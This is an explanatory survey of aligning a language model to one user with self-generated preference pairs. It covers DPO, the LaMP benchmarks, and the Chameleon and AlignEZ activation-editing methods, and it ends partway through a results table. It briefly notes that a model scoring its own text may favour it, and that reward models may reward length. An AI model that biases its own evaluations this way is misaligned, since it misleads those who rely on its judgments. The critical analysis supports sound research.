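# Aligning a language model to one user with preference data it generates itself

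## Preference training and the shortage of data about one person

Developers usually train one large language model for everybody, so its answers tend towards what people like on average. Personalization means adapting the model to one user, for instance so that it drafts emails the way that person would write them. Developers commonly teach a model what people like by giving it pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, but hardly anyone has the patience to mark enough pairs alone. Researchers have therefore had the model generate the pairs itself, starting from a small sample of what the user has already written or chosen.

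Nobody observes a user's preferences directly. The model infers them from the user history, which is the texts, ratings, tags or choices that the person has already produced and the model may read. This history is partial evidence and sometimes misleading, since someone may write stiff emails only because an employer expects them. Even when the history reflects the user's preferences well, the model can draw the wrong conclusions from it.

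### How a model learns from preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. To learn from such pairs, a training method needs a link between the verdicts and some underlying measure of quality. Most methods take it from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response a number r, its reward, and makes the chance that response A beats response B depend on the gap between their rewards:

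P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

The older recipe has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model on human verdicts, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rests on a known result about the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. The model that achieves it gives each response the probability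 it had under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. The reference model is a frozen copy from before preference training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(p(y) / q(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where p is the adapted model's probability for response y and q is the reference model's. The last term would be very expensive to compute, because it involves a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains, β · log(p/q), is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. DPO adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

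loss = −log σ( β · log(p(preferred) / q(preferred)) − β · log(p(rejected) / q(rejected)) )

Suppose a user tags bleak satires "dark comedy" where most people would put "comedy". For a new film of this kind, "dark comedy" is the preferred response and "comedy" the rejected one. Suppose also that the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.40. Before training, p equals q, so both implicit rewards are zero, the Bradley-Terry probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If a few training steps move the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.30, then with β = 1 the implicit rewards become log(2) = 0.69 and log(0.75) = −0.29. The gap is 0.98, the probability that the preferred tag wins is 73%, and the loss falls to 0.32. The model would still answer "comedy" if it had to give its likeliest tag, because the loss depends on how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model's and can fall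 before "dark comedy" becomes the likelier tag.

The choice of β strongly affects training. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. With β = 0.1, the shift in the example gives a probability of only 52%, so training on that pair continues to change the model. With β = 5, the probability is 99%, and training on that pair nearly stops. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate. But the loss doesn't distinguish difficult pairs from mislabelled ones, so a wrong label that conflicts with the model's current rewards also gets extra weight.

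### Why a crowd is easier than a person

Preference training developed with large datasets. One that Rafailov and colleagues used holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a human judgment of which is better. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and they tested what one person could achieve with fewer. One of the paper's authors labelled 500 pairs of responses from an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. DPO on those pairs did not bring the model to the author's own writing style. Results improved when the team fine-tuned the model on four of the author's texts before sampling the pairs. Even then, matching DITTO, the method the paper proposes, would have taken more than 500 labels, whereas DITTO needed just the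 four texts. The trial involved only one person, and Shaikh and colleagues call it preliminary, but their explanation is plausible: choosing between two responses conveys very little if neither resembles anything the person would write.

More annotators would not solve the problem, because the Bradley-Terry formula assigns one reward to each response, whoever is judging. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a formal reply to a casual one. The fitted reward for the formal reply is then about 0.85 higher. This gap describes the group well but has the wrong sign for someone in the other 30%. More data from the same population would make the estimate more precise without correcting the sign. For this reason, *PersonalLLM*, a benchmark designed around differing tastes, departs from earlier alignment benchmarks, which implicitly assume that preferences are uniform.

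A user's history is also in the wrong form for preference training. A folder of sent emails contains what the user wrote but none of the drafts they would have rejected, so even a hundred emails contain no preference pairs. The rejected responses have to come from another source, and most methods also need a source of judgments about which response is better.

In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model, rather than human annotators, compares responses using written principles. These principles are general, and Shaikh and colleagues object that they may not capture an individual's finer preferences.

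### Where the label can come from

Self-generated preference data are preference pairs in which the model being adapted writes at least one response and no person labels which response is better. Any decision by the model about which is better is a self-judgement, and it can enter the data in three ways.

The model can write the two responses under contrasting prompts. One prompt describes the user and asks for the answer that this user would want, while the other asks for an answer that ignores the user. The tailored answer counts as preferred and the neutral one as rejected, whatever they contain. *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in its method, Chameleon. Labeling takes little effort because the labels are set before the responses are written, but for the same reason nobody checks them. If the description of the user is wrong, every pair that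 relies on it is biased in the same direction.

Another option is for the model to finish its responses and then score them. Self-rewarding loops, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own judgments, often work this way. Such scores are sensitive to the wording of the question. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries of Reddit posts from a DPO-trained model with those from a rival method. The DPO summaries won 47% of the comparisons when they asked GPT-4 only which summary better covered the important information, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 was judging other models' work, whereas a model that scores its own text may favour it.

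The model's probabilities can also be used to judge responses without asking it which is better. Raw probability is a poor score because each additional word multiplies it by a number no greater than one, so longer texts almost always score lower. The implicit reward partly corrects for this by using the ratio of the adapted model's probability for a text to the reference model's. After some preference training, one can compute this ratio for two new responses and label the one with the higher ratio as preferred. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO-trained model could usefully label new prompts for itself. The risk is that the ratio reflects what the model learned from the earlier pairs, including their mistakes.

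DITTO avoids most of this by treating whatever the user wrote as preferred to whatever the model wrote, so the model mainly has to supply the rejected responses.

### Pretrained and instruction-tuned models

Contrasting prompts and scoring prompts both require a model that follows instructions. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, and may respond to a request for an email by adding more requests. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions paired with good answers, and often on many people's preferences too. The base model, meaning the model before anyone adapts it to the user, can be either kind, and the literature applies the word "base" to both. Chameleon's two base models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Flan-T5 XXL, are instruction-tuned.

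A drawback of instruction tuning is that it gives models a house style. Shaikh and colleagues found that GPT-4's emails used stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well" far more often than emails by models adapted to individual users. Starting from a pretrained model does not solve this. The same team gave pretrained Mistral a user's texts, either as examples in the prompt or through fine-tuning, but its output won only about 10% of comparisons against DITTO, which started from the instruction-tuned version. They suspect that a handful of examples is too little to teach a model both to follow instructions and to imitate a person.

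### What the tests measure

To test whether personalization works, researchers need to know what a user would have wanted. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) uses things that people had already written or chosen as a substitute. In each of the benchmark's seven tasks, the researchers hide one item from a user's record, and the model must reproduce it using the user's other items. The five tasks below matter most here. The history sizes shown are averages, and actual sizes vary widely between users.

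| Task | User history | Input | Target | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging | About 159 films with the user's tags | Description of another film | The user's tag, out of 15 | Accuracy, F1 |
| Product rating | About 188 Amazon reviews with ratings | Text of another review by the user | The user's rating, 1 to 5 stars | MAE, RMSE |
| Headline writing | About 287 news articles with headlines | Another article by the same author | Its headline | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
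| Scholarly title writing | About 90 abstracts with titles | Another abstract by the same author | Its title | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
| Tweet paraphrasing | About 18 tweets | ChatGPT's rewording of another tweet by the user | The original tweet | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |

Accuracy is the share of correct tags, and F1 penalises both missed tags and wrong ones. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference, in stars, between the predicted and true ratings. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is similar but gives large misses more weight. One version of the benchmark tests on users who are absent from the training data, and the other tests on the latest items of known users.

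None of these targets is a preference in the full sense. A film tag shows how somebody labels films, not which films they like. In product rating, the model is given the user's own review, so much of the task is judging the review's tone, and Salemi and colleagues concede that real reviews usually arrive with a rating attached. They also warn that models may have seen some of this public data during pretraining. Even so, *Less Is Personal* (2026) still uses six of the benchmark's tasks, with largely the same measures.

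The writing tasks use *ROUGE* (2004), a set of measures of the word overlap between a machine's text and one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If a journalist's headline was "Senate Passes Budget After Marathon Debate", then "Senate Passes Budget After Long Debate" matches five of its six words. "Lawmakers Finally Agree on Spending After Marathon Session" matches only two, though the journalist might well have preferred it. "Debate Marathon After Budget Passes Senate" is nonsense but gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it contains all six words. Its ROUGE-L score is low because the words are in the wrong order.

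ROUGE measures resemblance to one text that the user happened to write, out of many they might have accepted. Salemi and colleagues themselves point out that the standard text measures leave the user out of the evaluation, and Rafailov and colleagues note that ROUGE can correlate poorly with human preferences. On tweet paraphrasing, Flan-T5 XXL without extra training scored 0.453 on ROUGE-1 when it saw none of the user's history and 0.448 when it saw some. The reworded tweet probably shares so many words with the original that a model can score well by changing little. On headlines, the history raised the score from 0.163 to 0.182, or roughly one more matching word in every five headlines of about ten words each.

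Longer texts make the problem worse, since there are more acceptable ways to write them. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to emails, paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, and added METEOR, a measure that also counts synonyms and related word forms as matches. Scores on different measures can move in opposite directions. When GPT-3.5 wrote Reddit posts with access to the user's earlier ones, its METEOR score rose from 0.153 to 0.208 while its ROUGE-L score fell from 0.140 to 0.137.

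## Preference pairs written from a user's history

In Chameleon, a model reads part of the user's history, summarizes the user in a few words and then answers each new question twice. It follows the summary to write the preferred response and ignores the user to write the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues then adapt the same model, Mistral-7B-Instruct or Flan-T5 XXL, so both responses are self-generated. The prompts are fixed templates, and the model's weights stay frozen throughout.

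### From a film-tagger's history to a finished pair

Take again the user who tags bleak satires "dark comedy" where most people would put "comedy", and suppose that about 20 of the 159 films in their history carry this tag. Chameleon starts by choosing a few films, up to ten per user in the main experiments. A sentence-embedding model turns each history item i into a vector e_i, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions along which this user's vectors differ most. If the matrix W holds those directions, the position of item i along them is

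z_i = e_i W

and Chameleon keeps the items for which the length of z_i is greatest. Suppose one direction dominates, running from light films to grim ones, and five films lie at −0.8, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.9, measured from the user's average film. With room for two, the rule keeps the films at −0.8 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues describe such items as representative, but when positions are measured from the average, as is usual in principal component analysis, the rule favours a user's extremes over their typical choices. They preferred it to trained selection models because those can struggle when tastes shift quickly or the history is short.

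This step can introduce the first error. Each item contains a plot description and a short tag, so its vector probably reflects the plot far more than the tag. The user's unusual tagging habit therefore has little influence on which films are selected. Even a random sample of ten films would include no film tagged "dark comedy" about a quarter of the time, and no later step could then recover the habit.

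Next, the model writes two insights, each from a separate prompt. The personal insight describes the user's characteristics and preferences, based on the selected films and their tags. For the neutral insight, the model is instructed to disregard the user and describe the style of its own answer. For our user, the personal insight might read "films with bleak humour, labelled by tone", and the neutral one "rely on the description and name the main genre".

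This step is the easiest to get wrong, partly because the template places the insight after the words "The user prefers", although the history shows only how the user labels films. Somebody who often applies the tag "violence" may be warning others off. For our user, the model could conclude "prefers dark comedies", which confuses a labelling habit with a taste and might lead it to apply the dark comedy tag too freely. Models also misread better evidence than this. *POPI* (2025), which presents a method for improving such summaries, includes an example from before optimization. A model saw preferred and dispreferred explanations for an elementary school child and concluded that this user favoured formal, structured language and disliked a conversational tone.

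An insight can be accurate about a user and still not apply to a particular request. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) distinguishes a user's profile, which stays the same across requests, from the preference that applies to the current one. Chameleon's insight is a profile in this sense, because the model writes it from the history alone. For example, if the insight is that a user likes bleak humour, the personal prompt will apply it even when the request is to tag a war documentary, where that taste is irrelevant.

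The model then tags a new film, such as one about an undertaker who starts arranging his customers' deaths. Both prompts contain the selected history, the film's description and the list of 15 permitted tags. The personal prompt adds the personal insight and tells the model it is a personalized assistant. The neutral prompt adds the neutral insight and tells the model it is an impersonal assistant that does not consider the user's preferences or history. Ideally, the personal prompt produces "dark comedy" and the neutral prompt produces "comedy". Chameleon then appends each answer to the history, so the pair is two long texts that differ only in their last words.

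The neutral prompt thus includes the history that the model is supposed to ignore, and examples in a prompt tend to influence a model whatever the instructions say. The neutral answer may therefore be "dark comedy" too. An insight about satire might even change the personal answer to "social commentary" while the neutral answer follows the examples and remains "dark comedy". Training on that pair would move the model away from the tag this user would have chosen. The neutral answer may also be an invalid tag. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the personal answer is "Action" and the neutral answer is "Crime", which is not among the 15 tags.

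Finally, Chameleon discards any pair whose two answers are identical. This removes pairs with nothing to teach but does nothing about pairs that point the wrong way. Given the selected history and no insight, Mistral named the user's tag 19.8% of the time and Flan-T5 23.8%. Suppose, then, that over 100 films the neutral answer is right 20 times and the personal answer 30 times, and that the two agree on 60 films, 15 of them correctly. The filter leaves 40 pairs:

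| What the pair contains | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| The user's tag preferred, another tag rejected | 15 |
| Another tag preferred, the user's tag rejected | 5 |
| Two tags the user would not have chosen | 20 |

In this hypothetical example, the insight raises accuracy by half, but only 15 of the 40 surviving pairs rank the user's tag above another. The model may still learn something from the other 25 about how personal and impersonal answers differ, but what it learns won't necessarily suit this user.

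### A label that comes from the prompt

The label comes from the prompt, so no judge has to compare "dark comedy" with "comedy". Contrasting prompts also make the two answers differ more than answers to the same prompt, which may be nearly identical.

The idea predates its use for personalization. *RLCD* (2023) gives an unaligned model two versions of each prompt, one encouraging a quality such as harmlessness and one discouraging it. It labels the response to the encouraging version as preferred without scoring either response. A preference model trained on these pairs then provides the rewards for reinforcement learning.

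*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), which presents a follow-up method, argues that the automatic label can be wrong. The response to the positive prompt is not guaranteed to be better, because the model's grasp of instructions is limited and text generation is random. The method therefore has the same model score the finished responses, again using a pair of contrasting prompts. Chameleon has no scoring step. Such a score could catch a personal answer that failed to follow its insight, but it would help much less against a false insight, because a score based on the same description of the user would reward answers for matching that description.

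### AlignEZ and its check of the pairs

Chameleon adapts its design from AlignEZ, an earlier method by the same four researchers that aims for answers people in general would prefer. *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024), first titled *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, applies AlignEZ mostly to models that were only pretrained. For each query, the model describes how a helpful assistant would answer and how a harmful one would, then answers the query once under each description. The prompts for these descriptions suit pretrained models because they end with "Your answer to this query should:" and leave the model to complete the sentence. The researchers vary the contrast by task, using a creative assistant and a dull and boring one for writing, and a responsible assistant and a malicious one for safety.

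Pretrained models follow such instructions loosely. When the team grouped the descriptions written by Llama 3.1 8B, the typical "harmful" traits for safety questions included a commitment to protecting animals from harm. For commonsense questions, they included using natural language to sound like a human. To limit the noise, AlignEZ drops pairs whose responses are too close together in the model's own embedding space. This filter is stricter than Chameleon's, which removes only exact matches.

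Unlike Chameleon's pairs, these were tested. Adila and colleagues scored both responses in each pair with the Skywork reward model, which other researchers had trained on preference pairs from several domains. It served as an oracle reward, an outside standard that an experiment treats as the truth. The main table covers two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in it the "helpful" response scored higher in 55.8% to 71.8% of pairs. Randomly assigned labels would give 50%. The appendix adds two more models:

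| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and coding | 69.9% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 53.4% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 59.9% | 57.1% | 58.8% | 64.4% |
| Writing | 56.2% | 56.4% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Safety | 55.8% | 46.4% | 71.8% | 73.6% |

The average of these 16 figures is 61%, so the prompt's label and the reward model disagree on roughly two pairs in five. Adila and colleagues write that the rate exceeds 55% in every configuration, which is true of the main table but not the full one. The lowest figure, 46.4%, may be unreliable, because the average rewards beside it are identical to those for the 1B model. Larger models do not consistently write better pairs. The two smallest models did best on maths and coding, and the two largest did best on safety.

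As the number of pairs grew, the rewards of the helpful responses fell, the gap between helpful and harmful responses narrowed, and the texts became more alike, as measured by the average distance between their sentence embeddings. Adila and colleagues conclude that generating such data at scale for a method like DPO would probably be counterproductive. They favour representation editing, which changes the model's internal activations and can work with fewer pairs.

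These results concern general quality. The Skywork model gives a response the same score for every user, so it can't be used to determine whether our film-tagger would say "comedy" or "dark comedy". It is hard to guess how far the 61% would carry over to personal pairs. Chameleon's instruction-tuned models should follow the two prompts more faithfully than pretrained ones. But a model is trained on many good and bad answers, while its only information about this user is ten films.

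### What a check of personal pairs would need

Zhang and colleagues do not report testing whether Chameleon's pairs fit the user. They evaluate the adapted model and acknowledge that its success largely depends on how accurately and fully the base model captures the user's preferences. They also call for better measures of personal characteristics.

For film tags, a test would take very little work. LaMP's training data includes the user's own tag for each film, so one could count how many pairs mark that tag as preferred, how many mark it as rejected and how many leave it out, as in the invented example above. The writing tasks are harder to test because LaMP supplies the tweet that the user posted but doesn't record which of two rewordings the user would prefer. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) notes that the benchmark includes users' histories but no preference labels.

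The closest evidence in Zhang and colleagues' results comes from a rival method, LLM-Rec, which adds a summary of selected history items to the prompt. On film tagging, Mistral scored 26.2% with the summary and 19.8% without it, while Flan-T5 scored 21.4% with it and 23.8% without it. LLM-Rec's summaries are not the same as Chameleon's insights, and the prompts differ in other ways. Still, the Flan-T5 result shows that a model's summary of a user can fail to improve its answers. A preference pair built on such a summary would be labelled wrongly about as often as correctly.

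One could also check the insight before the model writes any responses. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a rubric for comparing a written profile with a preference that a benchmark specifies in advance. The rubric distinguishes profiles that state the preference specifically, state it in a broader but still useful form, omit it or contradict it. For our user, "labels bleak satires as dark comedy" would be specific, and "labels films by their tone" would be a useful generalization. "Enjoys films" omits the habit, and "prefers broad genre labels" contradicts it. Sorting insights this way would show whether bad pairs come from a misread history or from answers that ignore a sound insight. However, it requires users whose preferences somebody has already written down, which real histories do not provide.

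### Pairs written by a stronger model

Other projects use a stronger model to help build personalized preference pairs. These pairs are synthetic but not self-generated, because the model trained on them wrote neither response. Their success therefore provides little evidence of how well a small model could learn from pairs it generates itself.

*GRAVITY* (Dey, Rosa and colleagues, 2025) personalized book descriptions for 400 Amazon reviewers from the United States, Brazil, India and Japan. It first built a profile of each reader from their reviews. Genres that made up at least 10% of a reader's reviews counted as interests, and a classifier estimated personality traits. GPT-4o inferred values by predicting from the reviews whether the reader would support, oppose or be neutral toward each of 150 statements drawn from cultural theories and the World Values Survey.

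The profile then determined the labels on about 1,000 pairs per reader. For interests, the team paired genres and real book descriptions that matched the reader's tastes with ones from the most dissimilar genres. For personality, they took questions with contrasting answers from two existing datasets. For values, GPT-4o wrote three pairs of short scenarios per statement, 450 in all. In one pair for the statement "Leisure time is important in life", Maria switches off her laptop and joins friends for a walk, while John works late and calls leisure a waste of time. Maria's scenario is preferred if the profile supports the statement, and John's is preferred if the profile opposes it. If the profile is neutral, the pair is left out.

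This arrangement has an advantage over Chameleon's, in which the personal answer is always preferred, so the model also learns any constant difference between personal and neutral answers, such as length. In *GRAVITY*, the same scenario can be preferred for one reader and rejected for another, and such differences cancel out to the extent that readers disagree. However, one mistaken value spoils three pairs. The scenarios can also be faulty. The published examples show the same pair, about trusting foreign colleagues, under both a statement on trust and one on wives who earn more than their husbands, though this may only be an error in the table.

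Dey and colleagues checked part of the profile. They recruited 120 people, collected each person's views on ten value statements and had GPT-4o predict their views on the rest. Participants saw five of the predictions and agreed with 84% of them on average. That is encouraging, but seeing the model's answer first may have made participants more likely to agree. More importantly, GPT-4o worked from stated views in this test. For the 400 Amazon readers, it had to infer values from book reviews, and nobody asked those readers whether the inferences were right.

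The team used DPO to train one model for all readers. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct according to the main text, but the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct according to an appendix. GPT-4o, acting as each reader, chose the model's descriptions over the originals 82.5% of the time. Rewriting the descriptions without any information about the reader reached 63.5%, so much of the gain came from livelier writing. Training on a cruder set of pairs, in which GPT-4o wrote more and less engaging descriptions using only demographics, reached 79.0%. The detailed profiles thus added 3.5 points, as judged by GPT-4o, which had also inferred the values and written the scenarios.

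The 120 participants also ranked descriptions themselves, putting *GRAVITY*'s first 61% of the time, compared with 31% for a method that drafts and edits through prompts and 8% for the original. This is stronger evidence that people liked the results, although the profiles came from the participants' own answers and the trial did not include the cruder pairs.

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler contrast. GPT-4o-mini answered questions with and without a description of the user, and the answer written with the description counted as preferred. The team made 10,000 such pairs and used them to train small reward models. The users were invented by expanding 20 real profiles, so the description was correct by definition and the model did not have to infer it from a history.

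| Source | Writer of the responses | Model trained or edited | Basis of the label | Self-generated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The adapted model | Mistral-7B-Instruct, Flan-T5 XXL | Personal or neutral prompt | Yes |
| Adila and colleagues | The adapted model | Mainly pretrained Llama and Mistral models | Helpful or harmful prompt | Yes |
| Dey and colleagues | GPT-4o, existing datasets, real book descriptions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Inferred profile | No |
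| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Reward models based on Qwen2.5 and Gemma | Persona present or absent | No |

Tao and colleagues tested the reward models on comparisons that human evaluators had judged. They trained one model, built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 3,632 general helpfulness pairs, either alone or with the 10,000 persona pairs added. On questions written for a particular user, adding the persona pairs raised accuracy from 59.6% to 88.7% in the easy tier, from 64.3% to 71.2% in the medium tier and only from 62.7% to 64.8% in the hard tier. Two other models showed the same pattern. In the easy tier, the model often has to choose between a personalized answer and a general one, as in the training pairs. In the hard tier, it has to choose which of two similar answers suits the user better.

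Answer length may explain part of the gains even on the easy tier. On user-specific questions, a separate reward model rated the preferred answer as wordier in 84% of easy comparisons and 61% of hard ones. If the training pairs have the same bias, a reward model could do well on the easy tier partly by scoring longer answers higher, whether or not they suit the user.

A correct description of the user doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In Tao and colleagues' human comparisons, one losing response recommended an action film and suggested that the user write the arc of a motorcycle stunt in a physics notebook, next to their game sketches. The team classified it as over-personalization. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale, with assistants as recent as GPT-5.5. Evaluators who could not see the user's profile preferred the response written without it in 62.5%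 of comparisons. When they saw the true profile, the figure fell to 54.8%. A scrambled profile produced less than half of that drop, so most of it came from matching the response to the right person. Automatically marking the profile-based response as preferred would therefore have been wrong more often than right, even as judged by evaluators who saw the true profile.

Length may again be part of the reason, but in the opposite direction. Every assistant except GPT-5.5 tended to write shorter responses when given a profile, and those that shortened their responses most did worst. *UXBench Pro* also found profiles most useful when the right response depends on the user and the conversation has not yet revealed enough about them. Automatic labels should therefore be safest for such requests, but neither Chameleon nor *PersonaFeedback* limits its training pairs to them.

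## Changing the model with the pairs, and what this achieved

Chameleon uses the preference pairs for representation editing, which changes a model's activations, rather than for training with DPO, which would change its weights. An activation is the long list of numbers with which one layer of the model represents a text at a given position. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where formal and casual texts, for example, often lie apart along a particular direction. Chameleon uses the pairs to look for two directions, one for the user and one for impersonal answers. Whenever the model answers a question, the method strengthens the component of its activations along the user's direction and removes the component along the impersonal one.

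### Finding the two directions

For each pair, the model reads both texts and the method records their activations at every layer. To find the personal direction, Zhang and colleagues stack the activations h₁ to h_K of the personal texts into a matrix. They then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix down into its main directions, and keep the top one. This is the vector θ of length one that maximizes

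(h₁ · θ)² + (h₂ · θ)² + … + (h_K · θ)²

where h · θ measures how far an activation extends along θ.

This calculation doesn't use the neutral texts, and the published formula doesn't subtract the average activation, so the top direction tends to reflect whatever the personal texts have in common. Suppose two personal texts have the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number reflects that both are film-tagging prompts and the second reflects the tag. The top direction is (1, 0), which captures the task but not the tags, the only difference between the texts. Real activations are messier, but each of Chameleon's texts consists mostly of history and ends in a short answer, so the risk is considerable. Adila and colleagues reduce this risk in AlignEZ by subtracting the activation of the harmful response from that of the helpful one before applying SVD, which cancels out anything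 the two share.

For the non-personal direction, Zhang and colleagues use contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find knowledge inside a model without labelled examples. CCS fits a small classifier, g(h) = σ(θ · h + b), which turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1. For a personal activation h_P and its neutral partner h_N, the loss is

[g(h_N) − (1 − g(h_P))]² + min(g(h_N), g(h_P))

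The squared term is small when the two outputs add up to one, and the other term is small when either output is near zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.1, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. To reduce the loss, the classifier has to put the two texts on opposite sides of a boundary, and the non-personal direction is perpendicular to it. Swapping the two outputs leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS doesn't use the labels that mark which text is personal. Zhang and colleagues chose CCS because an ordinary classifier could overfit to the noise in self-generated labels. They tried SVD and CCS for both directions and report that SVD for the personal direction and CCS for the non-personal one worked best.

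The CCS loss is also used to choose which layers to edit. Chameleon edits those with the lowest average loss, because a low loss means that a layer separates personal from neutral texts cleanly. In each of these layers, it changes the output of the MLP, the small network that processes each word's activation separately.

### What the edit does to an activation

Let x be such an output, θ_P the personal direction and θ_N the non-personal one. Chameleon first adds the component of x along θ_P a second time:

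x′ = x + [(x · θ_P) / (θ_P · θ_P)] θ_P

It then subtracts the component along θ_N:

x″ = x′ − [(x′ · θ_N) / (θ_N · θ_N)] θ_N

In a two-dimensional example with the personal direction θ_P = (1, 0) and θ_N = (0, 1), the first step turns the activation (3, 1) into (6, 1), and the second turns that into (6, 0). The same steps turn (−3, 1) into (−6, 1) and then (−6, 0). The formula doubles the personal component whether it is positive or negative.

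SVD leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary, and the appendix to *Personalize Your LLM* gives no rule for choosing it. The formula doesn't need one, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) produce the same edit. This also means that the edit moves activations further from zero, on whichever side they already lie, rather than towards the user. If positive values favour "dark comedy" and negative ones favour "comedy", a film that starts at −3 is pushed further towards "comedy". The edit pushes consistently in one direction only if nearly all activations lie on the same side, which is most likely when the direction reflects something that all the prompts share. A common alternative is to add the same vector every time. Adding (4, 0), for instance, would move (−3, 1) to (1, 1) and (3, 1) to (7, 1), both towards "dark comedy".

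The removal step has a related weakness. Suppose that personal texts lie at +1 along θ_N and neutral texts at −1. Removing this component moves both to 0, which erases the difference between them without favouring the personal texts. The second step can also undo part of the first, because the two directions need not be perpendicular. If θ_N were (0.6, 0.8), the second step would turn (6, 1) into (3.36, −2.52). The personal component, which the first step had raised from 3 to 6, would fall back almost to 3.

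AlignEZ limits its edits more. For each query, it chooses among many directions according to whether they point the same way as the query's activation. To strengthen a helpful direction, it passes the component along that direction through a function whose output stays between −1 and 1, then adds the result, so (−3, 1) becomes about (−4, 1). To remove a harmful direction, it subtracts the component only if that component is positive.

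### When editing should help

Adila and colleagues analysed a simplified AlignEZ, in which the edit has the same form as Chameleon's. They assume that an activation is a sum of separate concepts, some helpful, some harmful and some irrelevant. Each direction contains a fixed amount of the concept it should capture, which is the signal, and random amounts of all the others, which are the noise. Their theorem states that editing helps when the signal in the directions is strong relative to the noise. If s is the square of the signal and n is the expected total of the squared noise, the edit multiplies a helpful concept, on average, by at least

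(2s + n) / (s + n)

Without noise, this factor is 2, as in the example above. It falls to 1.5 when n equals s and to 1.1 when n is nine times s. Removing a harmful concept leaves up to n / (s + n) of it in place, plus a further term for noise in the other harmful directions. The fraction n / (s + n) is zero, a half and nine tenths in the same three cases. The noise adds up across concepts, so many slight contaminations can do as much damage as a large one.

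The noise in this analysis averages zero, but the error from a mistaken insight doesn't average out. If the model has wrongly concluded that the film-tagger loves bleak films, that supposed taste becomes part of the signal, and a cleaner direction amplifies it more reliably.

Self-generated pairs seem to carry a strong enough signal to improve general quality. Adila and colleagues applied AlignEZ to four pretrained models on four kinds of task and had GPT-4 compare the answers with and without editing. The net win rate, which is wins minus losses, was positive in 14 of the 16 combinations and averaged 7.2 points. They also tested two editing methods, ITI and CAA, that take their directions from an existing preference dataset instead of self-generated pairs. ITI averaged 3.6 points. CAA averaged 7.4, slightly more than AlignEZ, but was less consistent, with results ranging from −11.6 to 44.2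 and only nine of them positive.

AlignEZ also worked as a supplement to DPO. Pretrained Mistral 7B matched the results of DPO on 25% of a public preference dataset when it was trained with DPO on only 1% and then edited with AlignEZ. Control was weaker where traits overlapped. AlignEZ could trade humour against helpfulness, but the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness were so similar that it couldn't change one trait much without changing the other. A user's traits could overlap in the same way, for example if all their short emails were also blunt.

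### Chameleon's results

Zhang and colleagues tested Chameleon on three LaMP tasks (film tagging, product rating and tweet paraphrasing) with both Mistral and Flan-T5. They compared it with the unedited models, which received the same prompts and selected history without the insights. They also compared it with LLM-Rec, which uses summaries of the history, and ALOE, which fine-tunes the model on example answers. In the table, higher is better for accuracy, F1 and ROUGE, and lower is better for MAE and RMSE. "New users" are people whose data was not used to determine the directions, and the last column shows how much of the improvement over the unedited model remained for them.

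| Model and measure | Unedited | LLM-Rec | ALOE | Chameleon | Chameleon, new users | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, tag accuracy | 0.198 | 0.262 | 0.307 | 0.396 | 0.363 | 83% |
| Mistral, tag F1 | 0.236 | 0.309 | 0.220 | 0.349 | 0.338 | 90% |
| Mistral, rating MAE | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.423 | 0.407 | 0.442 | 61% |
| Mistral, rating RMSE | 0.944 | 0.976 | 0.888 | 0.815 | 0.903 | 32% |
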